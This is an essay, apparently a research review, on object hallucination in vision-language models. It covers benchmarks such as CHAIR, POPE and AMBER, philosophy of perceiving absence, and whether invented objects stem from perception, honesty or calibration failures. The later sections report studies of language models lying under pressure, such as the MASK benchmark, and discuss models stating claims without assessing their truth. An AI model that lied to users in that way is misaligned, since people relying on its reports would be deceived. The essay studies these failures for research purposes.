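# Whether preference training can make multimodal models report only what they perceive

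## How a multimodal model turns a picture into a sentence, and how invented content is measured

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, sound or video as input as well as text. One that takes pictures and text is usually called a vision-language model. Such models describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and answer questions about what a camera has recorded. Their descriptions are fluent and mostly right, but they often include things that are not in the picture. When the invented thing is an object, the error is called an object hallucination.

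The term "hallucination" is older than today's models. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied programs that wrote one-sentence captions. Their opening example is a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone. One program added that she was sitting on a bench, but there is no bench in the photograph. The rest of the caption is correct, and a reader who could not see the photograph would have no reason to doubt the bench, since people sometimes sit on benches while talking on the phone.

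### From pixels to words

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, a projection maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words, and the language model writes the answer (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026, *HALP*).

*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) traces the first two steps in Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The encoder cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. Further layers then update each vector with information from the others. Finally, a small network merges every two-by-two block of patches into one visual token. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word, and a visual token is a vector that takes the place of a word in the input. Each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels,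 so an 800-by-800-pixel picture becomes about 625 tokens.

The projection can be as simple as a single matrix. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used one in LLaVA, an early open model that still appears in most experiments on hallucination. The visual tokens are H = W·Z, where Z is the encoder's output and W is learned in training. They first trained W alone, on 595,000 captioned pictures, and then trained W and the language model together. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, followed the same order at a much larger scale. They first trained the projection on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all the parts jointly on about a trillion, with plain text mixed in to preserve the model's command of language.

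Models convert pictures into tokens in different ways. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) describes an encoder, modelled on Kimi K3's, that turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 tokens. Gemma 4 12B Unified has no separate encoder. According to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), it projects patches almost directly into the language model, with one token for each square of 48 by 48 pixels.

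The language model then reads the visual tokens together with the question. It computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one to the text, and repeats the computation with the longer text. Liu and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer as a product:

p(answer | picture, question) = p(x₁ | picture, question) × p(x₂ | picture, question, x₁) × …

Each factor depends on the picture and the words already written, but the formula doesn't specify how much each contributes. Training on example answers raises this product, which can happen because the model makes better use of the picture or because it has learned which words tend to follow which.

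A model can also lose detail while taking in a picture. One photograph in *ResVision* shows a shoe with four white stripes. At the photograph's original size, the stripes fall within two visual tokens, and the model counts three. When the researchers enlarged the photograph fourfold, the stripes covered eight tokens and the model counted four, although enlargement adds no information. In another test, they placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A simple classifier could read the right count from the visual tokens every time. The language model's answers were nearly always right for fewer than ten shapes and always wrong for more than ten. So a wrong answer does not by itself show that the encoder missed something.

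### Why a fluent description can need so little from the picture

A person can complete a good part of a photograph's caption without seeing the photograph. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Some women are playing __ on the beach." A language model tends to fill the gap with "volleyball", but in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. The model's tendency to choose "volleyball" is a language prior, an expectation based on the words and on typical scenes, whatever the picture shows.

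Fang and colleagues measure this by having the model predict the missing word without the picture. They divide the probability of the model's most probable word by the sum of that probability and the probability of the correct word. If the most probable word were "volleyball" at 0.6 and the correct word were "soccer" at 0.2, the score would be 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. In all five models, tested on 2,839 such sentences, higher scores were associated with fewer correct completions when the picture was included.

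Part of the prior comes from the language model, which learns from text alone before it is connected to an image encoder. Training on pictures can add to it. For example, Liu and colleagues used a text-only version of GPT-4 to write the 158,000 training answers for LLaVA. They gave it captions and object coordinates, and it wrote answers as if it were looking at the photograph.

The objects that models invent fit this account. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested four models on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 types of object. Between 42 and 55% of the invented objects belonged to the ten types most common in the collection. In pictures with a dining table, 56 to 66% of them belonged to the ten types that most often appear alongside one. Rohrbach and colleagues had found a similar pattern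 in older captioning programs. Nearly every program invented dining tables more than any other object, often after the word "sitting". On average, an invented object was the sixth word of nine, by which point the earlier words had narrowed what could follow.

The effect has persisted as models have improved. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, collected pictures that break an expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They tested each model only on pictures for which it chose the expected answer without seeing the picture. When shown the pictures, eleven open models still favoured the expected answer in 18 to 36% of cases. Blurring the pictures made this worse. When the researchers applied the blur at the image size the model receives, the strongest blur cut the share of cases in which models chose the answer shown in the picture by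 20 to 48 percentage points. A stronger prior also made the expected answer more likely in nearly every model. Yet blur and prior strength together accounted for only 3 to 10% of the variation between cases, so they are poor predictors of any single error. Blur also made the expected answer more likely in three frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

The prior can help a model as well as mislead it. Pirates in pictures usually do have parrots, and an expectation that is usually right helps with a dark or blurred photograph. But the prior also makes test scores hard to interpret, because a model can be right about a picture and get much of the answer from the question. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) wrote four sets of questions about the same 540 pictures, and all eleven models they tested did worse on the set whose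 wording gave the fewest clues.

### Counting what is not there

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, the oldest of the common measures. A script finds the objects that a caption mentions, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person, and compares them with the objects known to be in the picture. CHAIRi is the number of invented objects divided by the number of objects mentioned. CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one invented object. The caption about the bench mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, one of which is invented, so its CHAIRi is 1/3 and CHAIRs counts it as a caption with an invented object.

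A model can do well on both measures by writing very little. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore also measures coverage, the share of the objects in a picture that a description mentions. The test uses 1,004 pictures and the prompt "Describe this image." Suppose the annotators have listed five objects in a picture: a woman, a phone, a dog, a bicycle and a tree. A model writes, "A woman sits on a bench talking on her phone, with a dog and a bicycle beside her." The description names five objects, one of which, the bench, is invented, so the invented share is 1 in 5. It leaves out the tree, so coverage is 4 in 5.

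| Description | Invented share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, bench, phone, dog, bicycle | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Woman, phone | 0/2 | 2/5 |
| Woman, phone, dog, bicycle, tree | 0/5 | 5/5 |

The second description has an invented share of zero, but it leaves out most of the picture. AMBER also reports two other numbers, Hal and Cog. Hal is the share of descriptions that contain any invention, which is essentially the same as CHAIRs. Cog is the share of mentioned objects that annotators had marked in advance as absent from the picture but likely to be invented by a model. If they had marked "bench" this way, the first description would score 1/5 on Cog too.

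These numbers can move in different directions. In 2023, Wang and colleagues measured an invented share of 7.8%, coverage of 51.0% and a Hal of 36.4% for LLaVA-1.5. *CLOSE* (2026) reports 7.6%, 74.5% and 60.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The much newer Qwen model mentions far more of what is there and invents at about the same rate per object mentioned, but more of its descriptions contain an invention. Longer descriptions alone could produce the higher Hal. If each mention independently had a 7.6% chance of being an invention, a description with five mentions would contain at least one invention about a third of the time, and a description with ten would more than half the time.

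CHAIR is also sensitive to things that have little to do with sight. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. The word matching is also crude. *CLOSE* points out that the official script counts some words as objects when they don't refer to objects.

Li and colleagues proposed POPE to avoid these problems. It asks the model simple questions ("Is there a chair in the image?"), half about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most common types in the collection, or from the types that most often appear alongside what is in the picture. The third set is the hardest, as one would expect if models rely on priors. Several models from 2023 said "yes" to nearly everything. LLaVA answered "yes" to 99% of the questions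 in the hardest set and got 51% right, and MultiModal-GPT said "yes" every time. A model that always says "yes" scores 50% on accuracy and 67% on F1, a common average of precision and recall, without using the picture at all. POPE scores therefore need to be reported with the share of "yes" answers.

POPE no longer distinguishes well between good models. *RePOPE* (2025) found that many models already answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, both for objects that were present and for objects that were absent. It also found errors in the labels, mostly for pictures labeled as containing the object. Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the models. *DASH* (2025) offers a harder set, built from pictures that had led several models to answer "yes" incorrectly. Two people checked that the object was absent.

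Some methods produce a numerical score instead of the yes-or-no answers that POPE uses. For these methods, researchers report AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kogilathota and colleagues predicted hallucinations from a model's internal states before it generated any text, and reached an AUROC of 0.93 on some models. On those models, an input that led to a hallucination scored higher than one that did not about 93 times in 100.

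CHAIR, POPE and AMBER all compare the model's statements with a list of what is in the picture, but they don't measure whether the model saw what it mentioned or guessed it. A model that writes "bench" whenever a woman is on the phone is scored as correct each time the picture happens to include a bench.

### Training on preferred answers

Preference training makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. It uses pairs of answers to the same question about the same picture, with the better answer in each pair labeled. People, a stronger model, or a program can supply the labels.

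Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, used a program to choose the preferred answers. They had a model write two answers about a picture and used a separate object detector to list what was in the picture. They preferred the answer with the lower CHAIRi and discarded pairs with equal scores. In the example above, the sentence with the bench would lose to any answer that invented nothing, including the one that mentions only the woman and her phone. They then trained the model on about 70,000 of these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns directly from the pairs and keeps the model close to its starting point.

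A pair of this kind marks one answer as better but doesn't show why. "Bench" can become less likely because the model now relies more on the part of the picture where a bench would be, or because it has learned to mention fewer objects or fewer benches. The invented share falls in all of these cases. Coverage partly distinguishes them. In the comparison that Compagnoni and colleagues report, a training method called REVERSE cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invention from 35.0% to 10.2%, but coverage also fell, from 51.7% to 26.9%. However, coverage counts all true mentions, so a lucky guess raises it as much as an object the model actually perceived.

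When a model writes "bench" for a picture that has no bench, the encoder may have lost the relevant detail, or the detail may have reached the language model without affecting its choice of word. The model may also have had weak evidence and written the word as if the evidence were strong. Which of these happened, and can rewarding better answers fix it?

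## What it is to see that something is absent

A model that writes "bench" out of habit can be right by luck. To explain what is wrong with such an answer, we need a concept of seeing that is separate from being right. Philosophers of perception have worked on that concept for decades. They were thinking of people, and some of their terms fit a model badly, but their distinctions help, especially in the difficult case where the thing is absent.

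### Seeing a thing and seeing that something is so

In *Seeing and Knowing* (1969), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished seeing a thing from seeing that something is so. In *Experiences of Absence that Get the World Right*, Baker-Hytch (2025) gives the example of a walker who sees an ammonite fossil without believing that it is one. The walker sees the ammonite but doesn't see that it is an ammonite, because seeing that something is so means coming to know it by sight.

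Seeing a thing takes much less. A forum post, *Dretske on seeing*, reproduces Dretske's definition, which says that a person sees an object when they visually separate it from its immediate surroundings. The object must look some way to them, and look different from what is around it, but they need not believe anything about it. A critical article, *Dretske on non-epistemic seeing*, points out that the definition covers both seeing a thing without having a concept of it, as a small child sees a carburettor, and seeing a thing without noticing it. Dretske thought that both were possible.

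A model's description consists of sentences, so everything in it is a claim that something is so. A dog in the picture may affect the visual tokens and still not appear in the description, much as a person can see a dog and not mention it. It is harder to say what it would be to see a missing bench, because no part of the picture is the missing bench and so there is nothing to distinguish from its surroundings. Few philosophers doubt that a visitor to New York can see *that* the Twin Towers are gone. As Baker-Hytch explains, they dispute whether the visitor can also see the absence itself, in the way one sees a bench.

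### Illusion, hallucination and false sentences

In *Touching Voids*, Cavedon-Taylor explains illusion and hallucination by dividing what an experience represents into an object and its properties. In an illusion, the object is there but lacks a property it seems to have, as when a white dog looks yellow under a street lamp. In a hallucination, the object isn't there. By this standard, a model's error is like an illusion when it calls a red bicycle green, and like a hallucination when it reports a bench that isn't there.

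But the resemblance is only in the sentences. Illusions and hallucinations are experiences, and people say false things without having either. Someone in a blindfold who guesses that a bench is nearby may be wrong, but hasn't hallucinated a bench. Conversely, a person who knows that two lines are equal may still see one as longer, and correctly say that they are equal. So we can't tell from a false sentence what went wrong before it. The same is true of a model, as the miscounted shapes in *ResVision* showed. In AI research, "object hallucination" refers only to the false sentence, which is harmless as long as nobody takes the term to explain the error.

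The lucky bench is close to what philosophers call a veridical, or accurate, hallucination. Baker-Hytch imagines a person who eats mushrooms that cause temporary blindness and a hallucination of an elephant, while an elephant happens to be standing there. The experience matches the scene, but the person doesn't see the elephant. Baker-Hytch argues that accuracy with a secure tie to the world is worth more than lucky accuracy, just as knowledge seems worth more than a true guess. The difference also matters in practice for a model, because the habit that made it report the lucky bench will also make it report a bench in the next picture that has none.

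### Reports of how things look

A cautious speaker can say that there seems to be a bench, or that something looks like one. Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), and Frank Jackson, in *Perception* (1977), distinguished several uses of such words. The epistemic use expresses a judgement. "It looks as if the café has closed" is usually epistemic, and the speaker may base it on a notice on the door. In the comparative use, "that looks like a bench" means that the thing looks the way benches normally look. Jackson's phenomenal use describes an appearance without saying whether it is accurate. The person with the two equal lines can say in this sense that the upper one looks longer, while denying that it is longer. Jackson tied this use to words for colour, shape and distance, so it does not cover "bench".

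When a model writes "there appears to be a bench", it may be describing a long, low shape in a dark corner, or tentatively inferring a bench from the fact that people often sit down to make a phone call. The wording is the same in both cases, and labeling the sentence true or false doesn't distinguish them, but only the first reports something in the picture.

### Pierre and the empty café table

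The standard example of seeing an absence comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* (1943). Sartre arrives at a café a quarter of an hour late for a four o'clock appointment with Pierre, who is always punctual. He looks at the room and the customers, and Pierre is not there. Does Sartre in some sense see Pierre's absence, or does he see only the room and then judge that Pierre is missing? People do say, as Sartre observes, "I suddenly saw that he was not there," even though there seems to be nothing to see.

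Sartre noticed Pierre's absence from the café because he had expected to find him there. Countless other people were also missing, but Sartre had no reason to notice their absence. Baker-Hytch describes a whole class of such cases, in which the observer already connects the object with the place through an expectation, a memory or a desire. Gow, in *Empty space, silence and absence*, argues that experiences of empty space and of silence are not experiences of absence.

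Farennikova, in *Seeing Absences*, holds that people literally see absences. Her example is a laptop that a thief takes from a café table while the owner is away. On her account, the owner's visual working memory constructs an image of the laptop, a template, and compares it with the incoming view of the table. The mismatch between them is the experience of the laptop's absence. According to Abath (2019), in *Frustrating Absences*, Farennikova's main reason for calling the process visual is that the template, the incoming information and the comparison between them all have a visual format. The template can be unconscious, and it doesn't require the person to expect the thing to be there. Someone who knows that a colleague will miss a meeting can still walk in and see that she is absent.

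This would explain why absences can seem immediate, and why the impression can survive a contrary belief. After the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, the North Tower lost its electricity and seemed to be missing at night, even to New Yorkers who knew it was standing. Baker-Hytch replies that an impression short of belief would explain this equally well, and raises a harder problem. If the owner had instead taken the laptop outside in a backpack, they would come back to the same empty table. If the owner in the theft case sees an absence, the table should look different in the two cases, and it is hard to say how. Most philosophers also think that people perceive only what acts on their senses, and it is unclear how an absence could cause anything.

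In *Seeing Absence or Absence of Seeing?* (2013), Jean-Rémy Martin and Jérôme Dokic replied to Farennikova that what people take for seeing an absence is a feeling of surprise. Their main argument, which Abath quotes, compares two series of boxes. The first ten boxes in each series contain a red marble. The eleventh contains a green marble in one series and nothing in the other, and both outcomes are surprising. Without the surprise, a person would still see the green marble in the first series, but would see only the bottom of the box in the second. Martin and Dokic find no further experience of a missing marble. They call the surprise metacognitive because it registers a failure of the person's own expectations.

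Surprise can't be the whole explanation, because people also experience absences that they fully expect. Cavedon-Taylor gives the example of the gap left by a pulled tooth, which unsettles the patient for days whenever they feel it with their tongue. Abath imagines going almost daily to an empty family home and still feeling the absence of his father's chair by the window. Surprise also doesn't account for which thing is missing. Baker-Hytch reports that Gow compares a person who can't find their wallet with one who can't find their wallet and keys. Both may be equally surprised, but they miss different things. Gow proposes that the person sees only what is there and also has an impression that a particular thing is missing. Mac Cumhaill, in *Absential Locations and the Figureless Ground*, suggests that Sartre perceives the café as a location from which Pierre is absent.

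The dispute remains open, but it matters less for a model's reports than it might seem. On all of these accounts, the experience depends both on the scene and on some prior idea of the missing thing, which the scene can't supply. As Baker-Hytch stresses, nearly everyone in the debate also accepts that the experience can be accurate or inaccurate.

A vision-language model can get the idea of a bench from the user's question or from its language prior. When the picture contains no bench, that idea can lead the model to describe one anyway or, if the model checks the idea against the picture, to report that there is no bench.

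### How people decide that something is not there

To conclude that something is absent, a person must believe that they would have seen it if it were there. A mismatch between the scene and their expectation isn't enough. In *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*, Mazor illustrates this by changing the laptop example. The owner comes back and finds a waiter blocking the view of the table, or has left their glasses inside. The view doesn't match what the owner expected, but they don't conclude that the laptop has gone, because they might not see it even if it were there.

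Mazor's example is a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a strong smell. The shopper smells nothing and suspects that the shop has none, but then wonders whether their nose is working, and sniffs a mandarin. Smelling the mandarin shows that their nose works, so the absence of a durian smell becomes stronger evidence that the shop has none, even though the mandarin itself provides no information about the shop's stock.

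Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let π be the probability that a bench is present before anyone looks, and let h be the probability that the observer notices a bench if there is one. For simplicity, suppose that the observer never "notices" a bench that isn't there. Then:

P(no bench | none noticed) = (1 − π) / (1 − π + π(1 − h))

Half of all pictures contain a bench, say, and an observer notices none in a particular picture. If the observer notices nine in ten of the benches that are present (h = 0.9), the probability that this picture has no bench is about 0.91. If the observer notices only three in ten, it is about 0.59. With closed eyes, h is zero and the probability stays at 0.5. How strongly the failure to notice a bench suggests that there is none depends on h, so the observer needs some estimate of their own ability to notice benches.

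Mazor and Fleming, in *Efficient search termination without task experience*, tested whether people have such estimates before they practise a task. They asked 1,187 people online whether a display of four or eight items contained a red dot. In some displays the other items were all blue dots, so a red one would have stood out at once. In others they were blue dots and red squares, which make a red dot harder to find. After a short practice with other shapes, each person saw only twelve displays. The first four never contained a red dot, so during those four nobody could have learned from earlier displays how quickly they would notice one.

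In those first four displays, each extra item in the mixed sets added about 18 milliseconds to the time people took to answer "absent". In the all-blue sets, each extra item added only 0.15 milliseconds. People stopped searching early in exactly the displays where they would have found the target quickly.

Mazor and Fleming argue that even if participants took in "all blue" at a glance, they relied on knowledge of themselves, because a glance can rule out a red dot only if the visual system represents, at least implicitly, that a red dot would have registered. They count even a threshold on a group of neurons as such a representation. This stretches the word "knowledge", but their second experiment supports the claim that people need not be aware of it. In that experiment, 887 participants searched by shape instead of colour, and 83 later ranked the easier search as the harder one. Even in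 this group, each extra item delayed "absent" answers by about 12 milliseconds less in the easier search.

People can also misjudge how visible something would have been. In *Confidence in absence as confidence in counterfactual visibility*, Schipper and Mazor had participants look for a letter in flickering noise, shown either large or small on the screen. Small letters were slightly easier to detect, but of the 214 participants analysed, 92 said afterwards that small letters were harder and only 38 said that large ones were. Participants were more confident with small displays when they correctly reported a letter (0.83 against 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1), and more confident with large displays when they correctly reported that there was none (0.78 against 0.76). Confidence in presence followed how visible the letters were, while confidence in absence followed how visible people believed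 a letter would have been.

These differences are small, and the evidence for them is mixed. In a second experiment with 138 people, confidence in absence was again higher for large displays, but size no longer affected confidence in presence. Schipper and Mazor's computational model of the task also did not predict higher confidence in absence for large displays.

Reaction times fit the idea that judging absence takes extra work. In *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain* (Barnett and Fleming, 2026), participants looking for a faint pattern in noise took an average of 0.32 seconds to answer "absent" and 0.28 seconds to answer "present". The paper also cites recordings from monkeys in which some neurons fire just before a report of absence.

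### Two readings of "report only what you perceive"

An instruction to report only what one perceives can be read weakly or strongly. On the weak reading, a model must not say something is in the picture unless it sees it there. On the strong reading, the model must also report relevant absences and the limits of its view, such as a corner too dark to make out or part of the scene outside the frame.

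A description that mentions only the woman and her phone satisfies the weak reading, even if the model never considered whether there was a bench. A listener will normally take "I see no bench" to mean more than this, namely that the speaker looked and would have seen a bench if there had been one. The sentence can also mean only that the speaker hasn't seen a bench, which is true of anyone with their eyes shut. According to Mazor and Fleming, the belief that one would have seen a thing distinguishes inferring that it is absent from merely not believing that it is present.

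| What the model writes about a bench | Idea of a bench, from the question or the scene | Check of the picture | Estimate of whether a bench would be visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| "There is no bench in the picture" | Needed | Needed | Needed, and high |
| "I can't tell whether there is a bench" | Needed | Needed | Needed, and low |

The strong reading should include the limits of view because people overlook them too. In *Perceiving Absence*, Forster, Jentschke and colleagues describe an "illusion of absence", in which people perceive the space behind an object as empty although they can't see it. The edges of a photograph also limit the view. If a photograph shows the woman only from the waist up, "there is no bench in the picture" may be true even though she is sitting on one. A user who wants to know whether she is sitting down needs to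 be told that the picture stops at her waist.

The strong reading can't require a model to report every absence. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* points out that far more things are absent than present at any moment, so a full list would never end. A sensible version covers the absent things that the user asked about or that the scene would lead a reader to expect.

True reports of absence are also easy to produce, because so many things are absent from any scene. A model that named an object at random and reported it missing would usually be right. Cavedon-Taylor discusses an extreme case, a brain in a vat that seems to feel the gap left by a missing tooth. The experience is accurate, since there is no tooth, but the brain is not in contact with any such gap. So a true report of "no bench" is weak evidence that a model based the report on the image. The evidence would be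 stronger if the model also reported a bench when someone added one to the same scene.

### Which terms need a claim about experience

One may object that a model doesn't see anything, and so can't report what it sees. The objection is sound for some of these terms. On Dretske's definition, an object that someone sees must look some way to them. Illusions and hallucinations in the philosophical sense are experiences, and so are Martin and Dokic's feelings of surprise. Applying any of these terms literally to a model assumes that it has experiences, which scores on picture questions can't establish.

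Other terms avoid the objection because they can be restated as claims about what depends on what. Dretske's *Sensation and Perception* (1981) describes theories in which perception picks up and delivers information and cognition uses it. Dretske criticizes such theories because they tend to conflate sensing and knowing, but the division itself doesn't mention experience. In this thin sense, a model perceives a bench if its internal state depends on whether the picture shows one, and it reports what it perceives if its sentence depends on that state.

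Researchers can then test the weak reading by removing the bench from the picture and leaving everything else alone. The word "bench" should disappear from the description. The lucky "bench" fails this test because the model would have written it anyway. The strong reading also requires "there is no bench" to change to "there is a bench" when someone adds one, and to "I can't tell" when someone covers the place where a bench would be. Farennikova's comparison with a template and Mazor's estimate of visibility also fit this thin sense, because both can happen unconsciously in people.

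Another objection is that dependence is too weak a standard for seeing. The output of a motion detector depends on whether someone is in the room, but few people would say that it sees them. A model might also rely on something that often appears with benches, such as a litter bin beside a path. A careful test can check for this by removing only the bench from the picture and keeping the bin. The motion detector does show that the thin sense of seeing falls well short of human seeing, but the thin sense is enough for asking whether training makes a model's reports depend on the picture. Whether a model believes what it writes is a separate question about honesty. A model can also avoid the first person and write "the picture shows no bench, and nothing hides the grass around her", which gives the user the same information without suggesting that anyone is looking.

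## Perception, honesty and calibration as rival explanations

Suppose a model describes a photograph of a woman using her phone and adds a bench that isn't there. Whether training can remove this error depends on what caused it. For example, a more accurate image encoder would not help if the model already detects empty grass there but writes "bench" anyway.

Under the perception explanation, the evidence that there is no bench never reaches the hidden states from which the model computes its answer. (A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input.) Under the honesty explanation, the hidden states represent that there is no bench, but the model writes that there is one. Under the calibration explanation, the model's wording is more certain than its evidence. Its hidden states slightly favour a bench, and it writes "she is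 sitting on a bench" when "she may be sitting on something" would have been about right.

A model may also answer wrongly because it fails to use evidence that its visual representations contain, which is easy to confuse with dishonesty. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) separates these errors from those in which the representations lack the evidence for the right answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that when a model looks at a picture of a blue banana and answers "yellow", its hidden states encode "blue" almost as strongly as when it answers correctly.

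One model can make all of these errors on different pictures, so the correct explanation can differ from one error to the next.

### Evidence that a model holds but does not use

To decide whether information is "encoded" in a hidden state, researchers ask whether a simple procedure can extract it. A difference in the state isn't enough, because even the image file differs according to whether there is a bench in the scene. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) uses "readout" for any procedure that turns a hidden state into a prediction. One example is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a single property from hidden states. Another is the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's state as if it were the last layer's to see which word it favours. The model's own answer is also a readout. If a probe can tell pictures with a bench from pictures without one, and the model's answers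 can't, the evidence reached the hidden state but the model's own readout failed to extract it.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a gap of this kind in language models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) sorts the errors of vision-language models by whether a middle layer carried the right answer. Its labels record only what the researchers observed. They are not claims that the middle layer "knows the answer", or that the model knows one thing and says another. This caution is sensible because a probe is separate from the model and is trained on labeled examples to find the answer in that layer, while the rest of the model may never have learned to use the information there.

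If a probe can find evidence in a model but that evidence doesn't affect anything the model does, a model that contradicts it is mistaken rather than lying. The same is true of a company that tells a regulator it has received no complaints while a complaint lies unopened in its post room. The company is wrong and perhaps negligent, but it isn't lying, because the letter has not influenced anything it does. A liar's belief shapes the lie and much of the behaviour around it. For example, a seller who advertises a garden bench, knowing that there is none, will try to keep buyers out of the garden until they have paid.

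### What would make an encoded fact a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for counting a model's internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each requirement to different degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy means that what researchers decode from the state is mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. For the bench, the decoded verdict should be right at least on plain, well-lit photographs.

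Accuracy alone is a weak test of whether a probe detects truth, because many other properties coincide with truth in any manageable set of examples. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that seemed to detect truth from a model's hidden states. The probes had been trained on statements like "Paris is the capital of France", with no negations. Their accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% on negated sentences, even after some training on other negated sentences, so they had not learned to detect truth. Similarly, a probe meant to detect benches can learn to recognize parks instead.

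Coherence requires the decoded verdicts to fit together. If "there is a bench" is decoded as false, "there is no bench" should be decoded as true, and "the bench is to the left of the woman" should get the same verdict as "the woman is to the right of the bench". Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so a method developed on benches should also work for giraffes and missing bicycle wheels. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model might track the truth in a different way for every topic, and it would then have beliefs of a sort, but nobody could read them systematically. They also cite weak evidence against uniformity in real models. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction corresponding to truth differed between affirmative and negative sentences about cities.

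The most important requirement here is use, meaning that the model must draw on the state as one draws on a belief. The natural test is to alter the state and see how the model's answers change. In Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical example, someone shifts a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model was using that representation as a belief, it should start recommending a newspaper for a walk in the rain. The equivalent test for a picture would be to switch the state from "no bench" to "bench" and then ask whether the woman is likely to be sitting down.

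Evidence fails this test by definition if the model never uses it. Real cases will be less clear. For example, the state may lower the probability of the word "bench" from 0.9 to 0.7 without changing the description, or it may guide the answer to a direct question but not a free description. The more the model uses a state, the more that state looks like a belief, and the more reasonable it becomes to ask why the model contradicted it. Even then, knowing that the model uses a state isn't enough to predict what it will say, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, true beliefs help a deceiver as much as a truth-teller.

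### How MASK separates lying from error

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept as true, and an inaccuracy as a belief that differs from the facts. They argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure only accuracy, so a model that learns more facts appears to become more honest.

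MASK contains 1,500 text-only examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood. Other prompts ask about the same proposition neutrally three times, with two indirect questions added for yes-or-no propositions. A separate language model identifies the answer each response commits to. If the neutral answers conflict, or the model lacks the knowledge, the benchmark records "no belief" rather than a lie. It also doesn't count an evasive answer under pressure as a lie.

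Applied to a picture that has no bench, the scheme would sort answers like this:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no bench", consistently | "There is a bench" | Accurate belief, lie |
| "There is a bench", consistently | "There is a bench" | Inaccurate belief, no lie |
| "There is a bench", consistently | "There is no bench" | Inaccurate belief, lie that happens to be true |
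| Inconsistent | "There is a bench" | No belief, no lie |

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. They list rates of lying for ten of them, ranging from 27% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60). There is no obvious reason to expect better perception to improve honesty when better knowledge did not.

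MASK also raises a difficulty for explaining invented objects as dishonesty. It elicits lies with prompts that give the model something to gain by lying. "Describe this image" offers no such gain, so anyone who calls an invented bench a lie has to identify a motive. Training that scores a guess above an admission of ignorance could supply a standing motive, but that would need separate evidence. A test with pictures would also have to avoid changing what the model believes. Ren and colleagues exclude text prompts that claim new evidence because these may do so. A user who writes "the bench she's sitting on is wooden, isn't it?" both pressures the model to agree and gives it testimony that the bench exists.

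The two approaches to belief give different verdicts when a model encodes the evidence but doesn't use it. Suppose the model reports a bench in every neutral answer, while a probe of its internal state indicates that there is no bench. Under MASK, the answer would count as an honest mistake. That seems the right default until someone shows that the state the probe detects functions in some ways like a belief.

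### Indifference to truth

A speaker can also fail to be honest without lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit, meaning talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. His typical bullshitter is a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "bullshit" describes what ChatGPT does better than "lies" or "hallucinations".

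Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, amends an argument by Hicks, Humphries and Slater. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead listeners about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which does not. They take indifference to truth to be the mere lack of an attitude towards it, so a program with no attitudes at all would automatically produce soft bullshit. Fisher replies that such a program might not count as saying anything, any more than the wind says "shhh" in the trees. Fisher avoids this problem by defining bullshitting as a process in which a model answers a fact-seeking prompt with a claim that it hasn't first assessed for truth.

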